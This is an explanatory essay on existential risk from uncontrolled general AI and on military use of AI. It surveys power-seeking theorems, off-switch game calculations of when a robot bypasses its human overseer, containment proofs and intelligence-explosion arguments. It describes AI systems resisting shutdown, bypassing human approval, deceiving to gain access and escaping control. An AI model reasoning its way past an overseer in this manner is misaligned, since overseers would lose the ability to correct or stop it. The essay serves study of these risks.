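# Existential risk from uncontrolled general AI, and what it means for military use

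## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently end humanity's power to shape its own future. The idea predates most of the technology. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably take control at some stage. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, which is rapid, self-reinforcing progress as AI systems improve AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about the risk, *Superintelligence* (2014).

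The claim has since reached lawmakers. Under a European Union code of practice, developers of general-purpose models have to assess four systemic risks, and losing control of the model is among them (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*). Armed forces are relevant because they are adopting AI and hold the most destructive weapons in existence. Their use of AI also raises a separate question, easily confused with loss of control, of whether today's much less capable military AI can start a war or kill civilians by error.

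### The claim as a chain

The claim has four links. Somebody builds a general AI. The system comes to pursue goals that its makers did not intend. People find that they cannot correct it or switch it off. The outcome is extinction or a permanent loss of human power. Since each link presupposes the ones before it, the probability of the whole is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(whole chain) = P(built) × P(unintended goals, if built) × P(no correction, given both) × P(extinction or permanent loss of power, given all three)

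Multiplying even chances for the four links gives one in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. The figure is only an illustration, but it shows why doubt about each link does not settle whether to act. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should already make the matter a security priority. The calculation also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. An AI system might slip out of control through a malfunction, without having an unintended goal, or people might hand over their decisions to AI without a struggle.

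General AI (often AGI) means AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Both definitions are close to those in the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 participants from 11 countries. The *Singapore Consensus* also takes general AI to imply a high degree of autonomy, and it does not claim that its definitions are better than others. The distinction between the two terms affects when people could lose control of AI. Some researchers think this could happen only with a superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

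Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A system is always aligned to somebody, so a weapon that does exactly what its commander wants is aligned to the commander, regardless of whom it harms. Alignment differs from control. According to Uuk and colleagues, a system that robustly pursues its developers' goals stays controllable, but developers might also keep control of a misaligned system by monitoring and restraining it. The third link in the chain can therefore fail even if the second holds.

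Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whose classification Uuk and colleagues use, argues that a machine built to obey orders literally is dangerous, because a literal reading of an order can do harm that the speaker never wanted. Some orders, such as "disobey me", cannot be obeyed literally at all. Developers can instead let the system apply common sense or model what the person wants. The systems furthest from literal obedience act on what they believe people would approve, without waiting for an order. Each step away from literal obedience prevents some accidents but makes the system's behaviour harder to predict. Officers face a similar trade-off when they decide how much latitude to give a subordinate.

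An AI would not need to be malicious to resist correction. The usual reason for expecting resistance is instrumental convergence, the claim that some means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources, are useful for very different final goals.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes lasting disempowerment and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation in its definition. A "global catastrophe" has a far lower threshold, which Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a chapter on military AI, set at one million deaths across several regions within a few years. A war could kill many times that number without being an existential catastrophe, if humanity were still able to rebuild.

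### Degrees of losing control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It may be temporary or permanent, and the two most influential definitions differ on this point. The EU code describes it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and leaves open whether they regain it. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by 33 governments, counted a situation as loss of control only if there was "no clear path to regaining control". According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the 2026 edition describes regaining control as expensive or even impossible, and reports that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

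*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025), grades events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The last three rows below follow this scheme, and the first adds the everyday case, which is less serious than those the scheme covers.

| Degree | Example | Do people regain control? |
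|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation | Software proposes the wrong target and an officer rejects it | They never lost it |
| Deviation | An AI agent deletes a database against instructions, or makes a purchase without asking | Yes, quickly and cheaply |
| Bounded loss of control | An AI system escalates a military conflict and triggers mutual bombing | Yes, perhaps at enormous cost |
| Strict loss of control | Human extinction | No |

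Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control at all, though they allow that some may be early warnings of it. They went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and judged 12 concrete enough to put a price on. Eight of the 12 came out as bounded and four as extinction. To compare them, they converted the economic damage D, in dollars, to a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log₁₀(D) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

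The scale's maximum is 550 trillion dollars in damage. The line between deviation and bounded loss is at about 62 on the scale, or roughly 1.4 billion dollars in damage. That dollar figure is adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events.

The scheme is useful mainly as vocabulary. Writers imagined the 12 scenarios, so the scenarios' distribution is not evidence of how often such events would happen. Stix and colleagues also used one cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show a harm that is severe but easy to stop, or mild but unstoppable. They left out human disempowerment as too uncertain, which leaves half of the chain's last link off the scale.

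Tkeshelashvili and colleagues instead grade how far the warning signs have spread. At level 0, nobody has observed any. At level 1, they appear only in research and testing, at level 2 in isolated cases in real use, and at level 3 as consistent patterns across several deployments. At level 4, there are widespread incidents and measurable harm, and at level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The warning signs can therefore reach level 3 without anyone being seriously harmed.

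Loss of control can be gradual, although both scales make it look like something that happens to a machine's operator at a particular moment. The International AI Safety Report separates active loss, in which an AI system behaves in ways that undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from open sources, contrasts the older picture of a single threshold with a gradual one, in which dependency accumulates until people no longer take much part in the systems that govern their lives. The wrong recommendation in the table becomes part of a passive loss if the officer has no time to check it and approves the next hundred as well, even if no machine resists.

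*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines control itself, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition requires saying who has control and at what level, since a general can lose control of a front while the government keeps control of the war. People can also lose control without an AI gaining it, because the AI disrupts what they were trying to do. The definition is so wide that loss of control becomes commonplace. Chin and colleagues accept that it has existed for a long time and at levels of AI far below superintelligence. An example of loss of control in this sense is therefore weak evidence that AI will cause extinction.

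### Military uses and the human in the loop

"Military AI" covers at least three uses that raise different problems. A decision-support system supplies analysis, targets or options to the people who decide. Maas and colleagues cite an early example, the DART software that US forces used to plan logistics in the first Gulf War. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, claimed that DART alone had repaid thirty years of spending on AI.

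An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons do not have to be intelligent. For years, dozens of navies have relied on automatic guns to shoot down incoming missiles, and torpedoes that home in on sound date from the Second World War.

General-purpose models are the newest type of AI in military use. Staff can use the same kind of language model as civilians to summarise reports, draft plans or write code. Nobody designed the model for a single military task, so no test can cover everything that staff will ask of it. A model used to draft memos becomes a decision-support system when an officer asks it which option to choose. If it is connected to other software, it can act as well as advise.

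The standard safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. This requirement does not establish that the person is in control, which also depends on what they can see and how long they have to decide. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and approval covers only deciding. If the same software also supplies the information on the screen, the person may approve an error they have no way of noticing.

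### Whose security

Governments usually discuss these systems in terms of state security: whether a state keeps its territory, its independence and its capacity to defend itself. The United Nations Development Programme proposed a different measure in its *Human Development Report 1994*. Human security is the safety of people, as distinct from states, from violence, want and loss of basic freedoms. The report has seven components:

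- economic security, chiefly an assured basic income
- food security, meaning access to enough food
- health security, against disease and lack of care
- environmental security, against the degradation of land, air and water
- personal security, against physical violence, including war and violence by one's own state
- community security, for people whose membership of a group exposes them to attack
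- political security, meaning basic rights and freedom from repression

The two kinds of security often go together, since people seldom fare well when their state collapses under invasion, but a measure that helps one can harm the other. Software that lets an army strike faster might strengthen the state by deterring a neighbour, while raising the danger for everyone who lives near a possible target. An attack that cuts off electricity may kill few people directly and still damage health, food and income for months, and a count of battlefield deaths would miss most of that harm. Human extinction would end both kinds of security, but far less severe events can also do people great harm.

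### Three routes to military matters

The general worry about AI connects with armed forces by three routes, and they depend on different parts of the chain.

One is rivalry. States that fear falling behind may rush to develop general AI and leave less time to make it safe. Barrett and colleagues list geopolitical pressure of this kind among the concerns in the literature on existential risk. Even when no weapon is involved, rivalry affects the first link, and also the second if haste makes alignment worse.

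Another is access, since armed forces may connect AI systems to weapons or to the command of weapons, giving a system that escapes control more means to do harm. Barrett and colleagues name nuclear command as one place where control could fail. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) puts forward three hypotheses about wars among smaller powers: that they make misaligned systems more likely to enter service, make those systems more likely to have risky powers, and make problems harder to detect and repair. It acknowledges that these mechanisms rest on less evidence than the ones it proposes for great-power escalation and terrorism.

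The remaining route is error, which does not require general AI. Military systems will probably share the weaknesses of other AI systems, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues. The Global Challenges Foundation, in *AI in military decision-making* (2025), warns of false alarms in early-warning systems and of weaker confidence in a "second strike", the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Barrett and colleagues stress that an AI system can operate exactly as trained and still create a hazard in combination with everything around it. Maas and colleagues judged nuclear weapons more likely than swarms of armed drones to cause a global catastrophe, because drones in the necessary numbers could not yet compete on cost with existing means of mass killing. Their market figures date from 2020, so the cost comparison may be out of date.

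Errors can kill very many people without making extinction by a runaway AI any more likely. A misidentified target is a reason to worry about that software and the people relying on it, but it gives little evidence about whether a superintelligence would resist correction.

### What each kind of evidence can test

Theoretical arguments can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, for instance that a system with a fixed goal would have reason to avoid being switched off, but not that companies will build such systems. Surveys and warnings show what informed people believe and how far they disagree, but nobody has a track record in forecasting human extinction.

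Tests and incidents give more direct evidence about AI systems. They can show that a real system deceived its users or exceeded its instructions under particular conditions, but it is hard to infer from this what would happen under other conditions. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and found none whose results carried over strongly to real use. They suspect that responsible researchers could never run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities, so the lack of such a test is poor evidence of safety.

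Scenario studies can test whether a proposed path to extinction is physically possible and where it would run into obstacles, but not how probable it is. Simulated nuclear crises show what language models choose in a game, without a government's real institutions and fears. Military accidents involve real weapons and real deaths, but most of the machines were far simpler than general AI. They mainly test the route through error and the value of human supervision. Conflict data can measure harm to civilians, though they rarely isolate the share that AI caused. The most direct evidence on the rivalry route is the record of attempts at restraint, which shows whether states and companies have held back when they expected others to go ahead.

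## Theoretical arguments that a general AI could not be controlled

The theoretical case for losing control concerns the middle of the chain, where a general AI acquires goals that nobody intended and people then fail to correct it. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that almost any goal-directed machine would find reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Bostrom turned this into a general argument, first in a paper of 2012 and then in *Superintelligence*. In its full form, the argument has five steps:

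1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake), so a more intelligent machine does not automatically have better goals.
2. For most final goals, it helps to stay switched on, to keep the goal unchanged and to gain resources.
3. Intelligent machines will therefore tend to do these things.
4. Some will do them to such an extent that humanity permanently loses its power.
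5. Developers cannot reliably prevent this, whether by choosing the machine's goals, by switching it off or by confining it.

Researchers have tried to prove parts of this mathematically. The proofs are sound, but they establish less than their titles suggest.

### Goals, intelligence and survival

Bostrom calls the independence of goals and intelligence the orthogonality thesis. A chess program, for example, can be skilled at winning without any sense of whether winning matters. The thesis implies that intelligence alone would not make a superintelligence value human life. Some philosophers dispute this because they think a fully rational being would recognise moral truths and act on them. Even if the thesis is right, it only concerns which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible. Companies do not choose an AI's goals at random, and the thesis cannot be used to estimate how likely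 their methods are to produce a given goal.

Stuart Russell argues that a machine with no feelings about its own existence would still have a reason to avoid shutdown if shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. His example is a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, rejects this argument. In 2019, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to survive and dominate comes from evolution, and that machines will lack it unless somebody builds it in.

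LeCun is probably right about instincts, but the coffee argument requires only a machine that plans ahead and takes its own shutdown into account. An AI agent that works on a task for days might do both, unlike a program that sorts photographs. Bostrom's argument also depends on what it means for an action to "promote" a goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin doubts that the leading accounts of promotion support Bostrom's conclusions about the danger of AI.

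### The power-seeking theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states the argument mathematically. It models a series of choices as a Markov decision process with a finite set of states, in which each action moves the agent from one state to another. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The paper uses optimal policies as a stand-in for high intelligence.

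They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to do well from there, across many possible reward functions:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. A state has more power when it gives the agent more options. For example, if each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state, which leads nowhere else, has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state in which the agent can either stay put or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

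Turner and colleagues then prove that, in many environments, most reward functions make it best to keep options open. They define "most" by taking a reward function and shuffling its numbers among the states in every possible way. Suppose an agent can end up permanently in one of three states: off, busy in room A or busy in room B. The rewards are 3, 2 and 1, and there are six ways to assign them. "Off" gets the 3 in two of the six, so an agent that maximises its long-run reward stays on in the other four. With 99 ways of staying on, it would choose shutdown in only 1 per cent of the shuffles. Likewise, in the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it best not to run into a ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring.

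This answers LeCun on one point, because the agent avoids shutdown due to the layout of its environment, without anyone giving it a survival instinct. However, the argument makes the demanding assumptions that the agent sees the whole state of its world and behaves optimally, which trained systems rarely do in complicated settings. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumption of optimal behaviour. It requires only that changing some setting, such as the agent's utility function, can redirect the agent's choices to different outcomes. Any agent that decides by the expected utility of outcomes meets this requirement.

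A more serious objection, which Thorstad (2026) raises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is that a count of shuffled reward functions is not a probability. In his example, he assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of shuffles that would make him do harm, but it does not make him any more dangerous. Turner and colleagues concede that some shuffles may be likelier than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The count would be a good guide to real systems only if training picked goals more or less at random.

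Thorstad also shows that the count depends heavily on how the model is set up. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour going to Dreamland. Either engineers could remove the danger by adding Dreamland to a machine's options, or a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

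### From some power to all of it

A machine might value power without valuing it enough to overthrow anyone. Thorstad separates three easily confused claims: that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, that intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means, and that they are likely to pursue them so far that humanity would permanently lose its power if they succeeded. A forecast of catastrophe needs the third claim, which is far stronger than the other two. Thorstad uses money as an example. It would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

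Turner and colleagues link avoiding shutdown to seizing resources in a single sentence, which they label a conjecture. They suggest that agents that care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking takes power away from other agents.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the question, assuming that an agent's desires are random. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and a bias towards preserving one's desires, the second of which supports part of Bostrom's thesis. According to Thorstad, Gallow's work finds that such agents may also favour keeping their options open, but disempowering people might close off options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad concludes that nobody can derive dangerous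 power-seeking from rationality alone. The argument also needs assumptions about what the machine wants and how it came to want it.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, also philosophers, compare AI systems with nation states. A state that seeks power will not necessarily destroy all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because rivals that can hit back also restrain states, and a superintelligence might have no such rivals.

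The weakest step in the argument is the claim that an AI that seeks some power would seek all of it. The claim still has some force, because an agent whose goal has no upper limit and gives no weight to people would have no reason of its own to stop. How worrying this is depends on whether developers can avoid building such an agent.

### Whether training can fix a system's goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that present methods are inadequate for controlling a general AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well in training. They do not write its goals directly, and nobody can work out the goals from the numbers. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour in new situations.

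Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had surviving children, but it produced people who like sugar and sex, and who went on to invent artificial sweeteners and contraception. They expect a superintelligence's goals to be at least as far from what its makers wanted. They also think humanity would get only one attempt, because a failure would kill everyone.

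Thorstad describes several small examples of training going wrong. One agent was rewarded for minimising the number of tomatoes that visibly needed water, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. The first agent's reward was badly chosen, while the second agent drew the wrong lesson from a sensible reward. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that it is generally wrong to expect trained systems to pursue reward itself. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares, because it means that choosing the right reward does not determine the system's goal. It also weakens the link between Turner's theorems and real systems, since the original theorems describe agents that maximise their reward function.

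Thorstad accepts that goals will go wrong to some degree, but argues that the degree matters. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it would accept disempowerment to achieve it. He thinks language models are unlikely to go so badly wrong, because they have learned from an enormous range of human writing and can interpret instructions sensibly. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. The model said it would not, and gave moral reasons.

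That exchange is weak evidence, because the model gave the right answer to a question with an obvious answer, and Yudkowsky and Soares fear a system that knows what people want and does something else. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wished to disempower humanity would have no reason to announce it. Tests are needed to find out what models do when they face shutdown.

It is also unclear whether a machine would resist later attempts to correct its goals. The bias towards preserving desires that Gallow describes suggests that it might. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a machine could let developers rewrite its goals without being irrational, but it would not necessarily do so.

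Yudkowsky and Soares claim, with good reason, that nobody can currently guarantee a trained system's goals. That alone does not justify their near-certainty that the goals would be lethal.

### The off-switch game

If developers cannot guarantee a system's goals, they might still be able to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a simple game between a person and a robot. The robot's only aim is to benefit the person, but it is unsure whether a particular action would do so. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which has a payoff of zero.

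Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is then worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

A person who always judges correctly will allow the action if it is good and block it if it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, twice as much. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone because it learns from the person's decision whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly better whenever the person is rational and the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

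People make mistakes, however. Suppose that the person makes the wrong decision with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × (1 − q) × 10 − 0.2 × q × 20 = 8 − 12q

This falls below 4 once q exceeds one third, and a robot that cares only about the person's interests would then bypass the person. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch.

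The robot also has less reason to wait for the human when it is more confident that the action is good. If it puts that probability at 0.95, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5q, so waiting is better only if the human's error rate, q, is below about 9.5 per cent. If the robot is certain that the action is good, any chance of human error makes acting at once the better choice. Developers could deliberately keep the robot unsure, but that would make it less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

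The game is partly good news, since it describes a machine that has a reason to accept shutdown. But it assumes that the robot already aims to benefit the person, and Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to ensure that. It also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

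*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and argues that the specific patterns in the original are typically unrealistic. It is still broadly true that whether a well-meaning machine defers to people depends on how unsure it is and how reliable it thinks they are.

### Deferring under time pressure

Battlefield time pressure will probably raise q. An officer with ten seconds to judge a radar track can check less than one with ten minutes, and fear and fatigue further impair judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a person who mostly errs when little is at stake. That assumption may fail in war, where some of the most serious decisions have to be made very quickly.

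Delay itself can also do harm, since a target may escape or a missile may land. If the delay subtracts 1 point, waiting is worth 7 − 12q, and the robot bypasses the officer once q exceeds a quarter. If it subtracts 4 points, waiting is not worthwhile even with a perfect officer. Designers can make the robot more willing to wait by penalizing it for bypassing the officer. A 4-point penalty would raise the original threshold from one third to two thirds.

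The machine's incentive to bypass the officer also depends on which errors the officer makes. Let a be the probability that the officer blocks a good action, and b the probability that the officer allows a bad one. If delay causes no loss, waiting is worth 8 − 8a − 4b. An officer who has no time to look and approves everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so waiting is worth 4, the same as acting at once. The machine gains nothing by bypassing this officer, but the officer adds no protection either. An officer who freezes, so that every strike lapses, has a = 1 and b = 0. Waiting is then worth nothing, which gives the machine a reason to bypass the officer.

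Commanders might also conclude that their officers approve actions too slowly, and remove the approval step themselves. This would be a passive loss of control.

### Whether anyone could guarantee containment

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no general procedure can guarantee a correct check of what a machine would do before developers let it act. Such a check would be an alternative to relying on the machine's cooperation. The proof builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

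Suppose a perfect harm checker existed, a program that could determine whether any other program would harm people. For any program T, someone could write a new program that runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, runs a routine that harms people. The new program causes harm if and only if T stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T stops. No program can determine this for every T, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

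To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge takes the dangers of AI seriously, but its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) objects to the conclusion that people drew from this. It points out that developers need to check only the program they have built, not arbitrary programs. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem can be proved even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers have verified that an operating system works as specified, and they could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. CSER adds that a system can still be too complicated to predict in practice.

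An example from Alfonseca and colleagues' own paper supports the reply. A "busy beaver" is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, given a fixed number of internal states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2016, nobody knew whether the best five-state program found so far was a busy beaver, because nobody had managed to analyze about 40 others. An online collaboration settled the question in 2024 by working through the remaining cases.

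The proof also uses a stricter definition of control than safety requires. Alfonseca and colleagues define control as blocking every harmful program while allowing every harmless one. A cautious checker could stop every harmful program by blocking whatever it cannot verify, but it would also block many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues reply, in effect, that this would be too restrictive, because formal verification works only for restricted programs, and the problems people want a superintelligence to solve, such as epidemics and poverty, are too open-ended for such restrictions.

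Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that nobody can verify every possible AI, but they argue that developers can build safe systems from parts already proved safe. In one design, a judge program inspects each output and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless default. A weapon could use such a filter to hold fire outside a marked area. But the guarantee depends on the judge being correct, and "never attack civilians" is much harder to program than a boundary on a map. Developers could not test every input in advance instead, because inputs of just 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, allow more than 10³⁰ combinations.

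Melo and colleagues also warn that the guarantee requires a system that is certain to stop. A language model that produces one answer of limited length meets this condition. If developers run the model in a loop so that it can act repeatedly as an agent, it may never stop unless they limit the number of steps. That limit would make the system easier to check but less able to carry out long tasks.

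The containment result is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises a universal safety test, but it provides very little evidence about whether a particular AI system would escape.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the debate focuses too much on the AI system itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can keep control by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and fail-safes. They doubt that anyone would give an AI system great power before it had proved reliable in less important work, where a system that took instructions absurdly literally would already have failed.

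This is a good answer to the fear of a clumsy superintelligence, but a weaker one to the fear of a deceptive system, which might do small tasks well to gain access to larger ones. It also assumes that organisations can safely wait for evidence of reliability, but an army that expects its enemy to automate first might not wait.

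## Theoretical arguments that competing states could not stop its development

Two arguments suggest that nobody could stop the development of general AI. The first is that AI progress might become too fast for governments to follow. The second is that competing states would each refuse to slow down alone. A government might believe that general AI is dangerous and still build it, for fear that another government would build it first. The arguments reinforce each other, since a state has most reason to race if a small lead could quickly grow into a large one.

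### How an intelligence explosion would work

Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) set out a modern version in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, in which AI improves through better software alone. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to automate AI research.

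In this version, AI systems that match human experts at AI research join the research workforce. If they cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. These AI researchers improve the software, which lets the same computers run more and better AI researchers. Software is the quickest route because a company can use an improved system almost at once, while new chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

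Several things could slow this loop. The easiest discoveries come first, so each further step takes more work. Experiments need computing power, and training needs data. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and some take time, such as a large training run, which can last three months or more.

Researchers use a number, r, the returns to research effort, to express the balance between a growing workforce and discoveries that become harder to make. Once AI does all the research, progress slows if r is below 1, continues at the same rate if r equals 1, and accelerates for as long as r is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half.

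### Whether the growth would last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) doubts that growth of this kind could continue for long. He questions the claim that AI systems would improve themselves until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Exponential growth is often too slow for that. At 2 per cent a year, for example, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Advocates of the claim therefore tend to assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

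Thorstad thinks such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often levels off. World population, for example, seemed to grow hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026.

He expects discoveries to become harder, as they have in other fields. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip only by spending far more on research, as research productivity fell eighteenfold. Replacing human researchers with machines would not change this, because the problems themselves become harder.

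Chan and colleagues reply that r already accounts for diminishing returns and that the estimates are still above 1. This answers part of the objection, but the estimates describe past research, and Thorstad argues that returns will fall further as the easy improvements run out. He allows that this may do little to stop research from going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge, but he sees it as a serious obstacle over many rounds of self-improvement.

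His argument about bottlenecks is also stronger against an unlimited explosion than against a large acceleration. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but cannot speed up the last tenth, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. The same limit in research would rule out a thousandfold acceleration but allow the tenfold one that worries Chan and colleagues.

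Computing power is the bottleneck with the most direct evidence. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must. Small experiments sometimes predict results at larger scales well, but they may miss what matters at the frontier. Thorstad adds that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. Someone who expects an explosion could answer that rapid progress in AI research does not require equally rapid progress in other fields, but would then have to explain how the resulting system became so powerful outside AI research.

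By 2026, there was more evidence of AI doing AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. These are a company's figures about its own products, and they measure who did the work, not how fast the research advanced. If AI did 26 per cent of a project instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, the project would finish only about a third faster.

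Chan and colleagues accept that the productivity gains are still too small for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. They note that GPT-6, an OpenAI model released in September 2026, failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Some extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, but Chan and colleagues call these tentative.

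Much of the dispute depends on how large an explosion each side has in mind. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) defend the hypothesis against its recent critics, but they define it as a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research, which is a much weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. The evidence reasonably supports a large, temporary acceleration, which could be enough to cause serious trouble for governments, but it gives little support to growth without any visible limit.

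### Less time to intervene

Suppose a government needs a year to turn a warning into an enforceable rule. If AI progress were ten times faster than it is now, the technology would advance as much in that year as it would in ten years at today's pace. By the time the rule took effect, the systems it covered might no longer be in use.

Faster research could also speed up protection, but unevenly. Chan and colleagues expect that defences against cyberattacks might keep pace, since both attack and defence are largely digital. Defending against biological threats is harder because, although AI might help design both viruses and vaccines, a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

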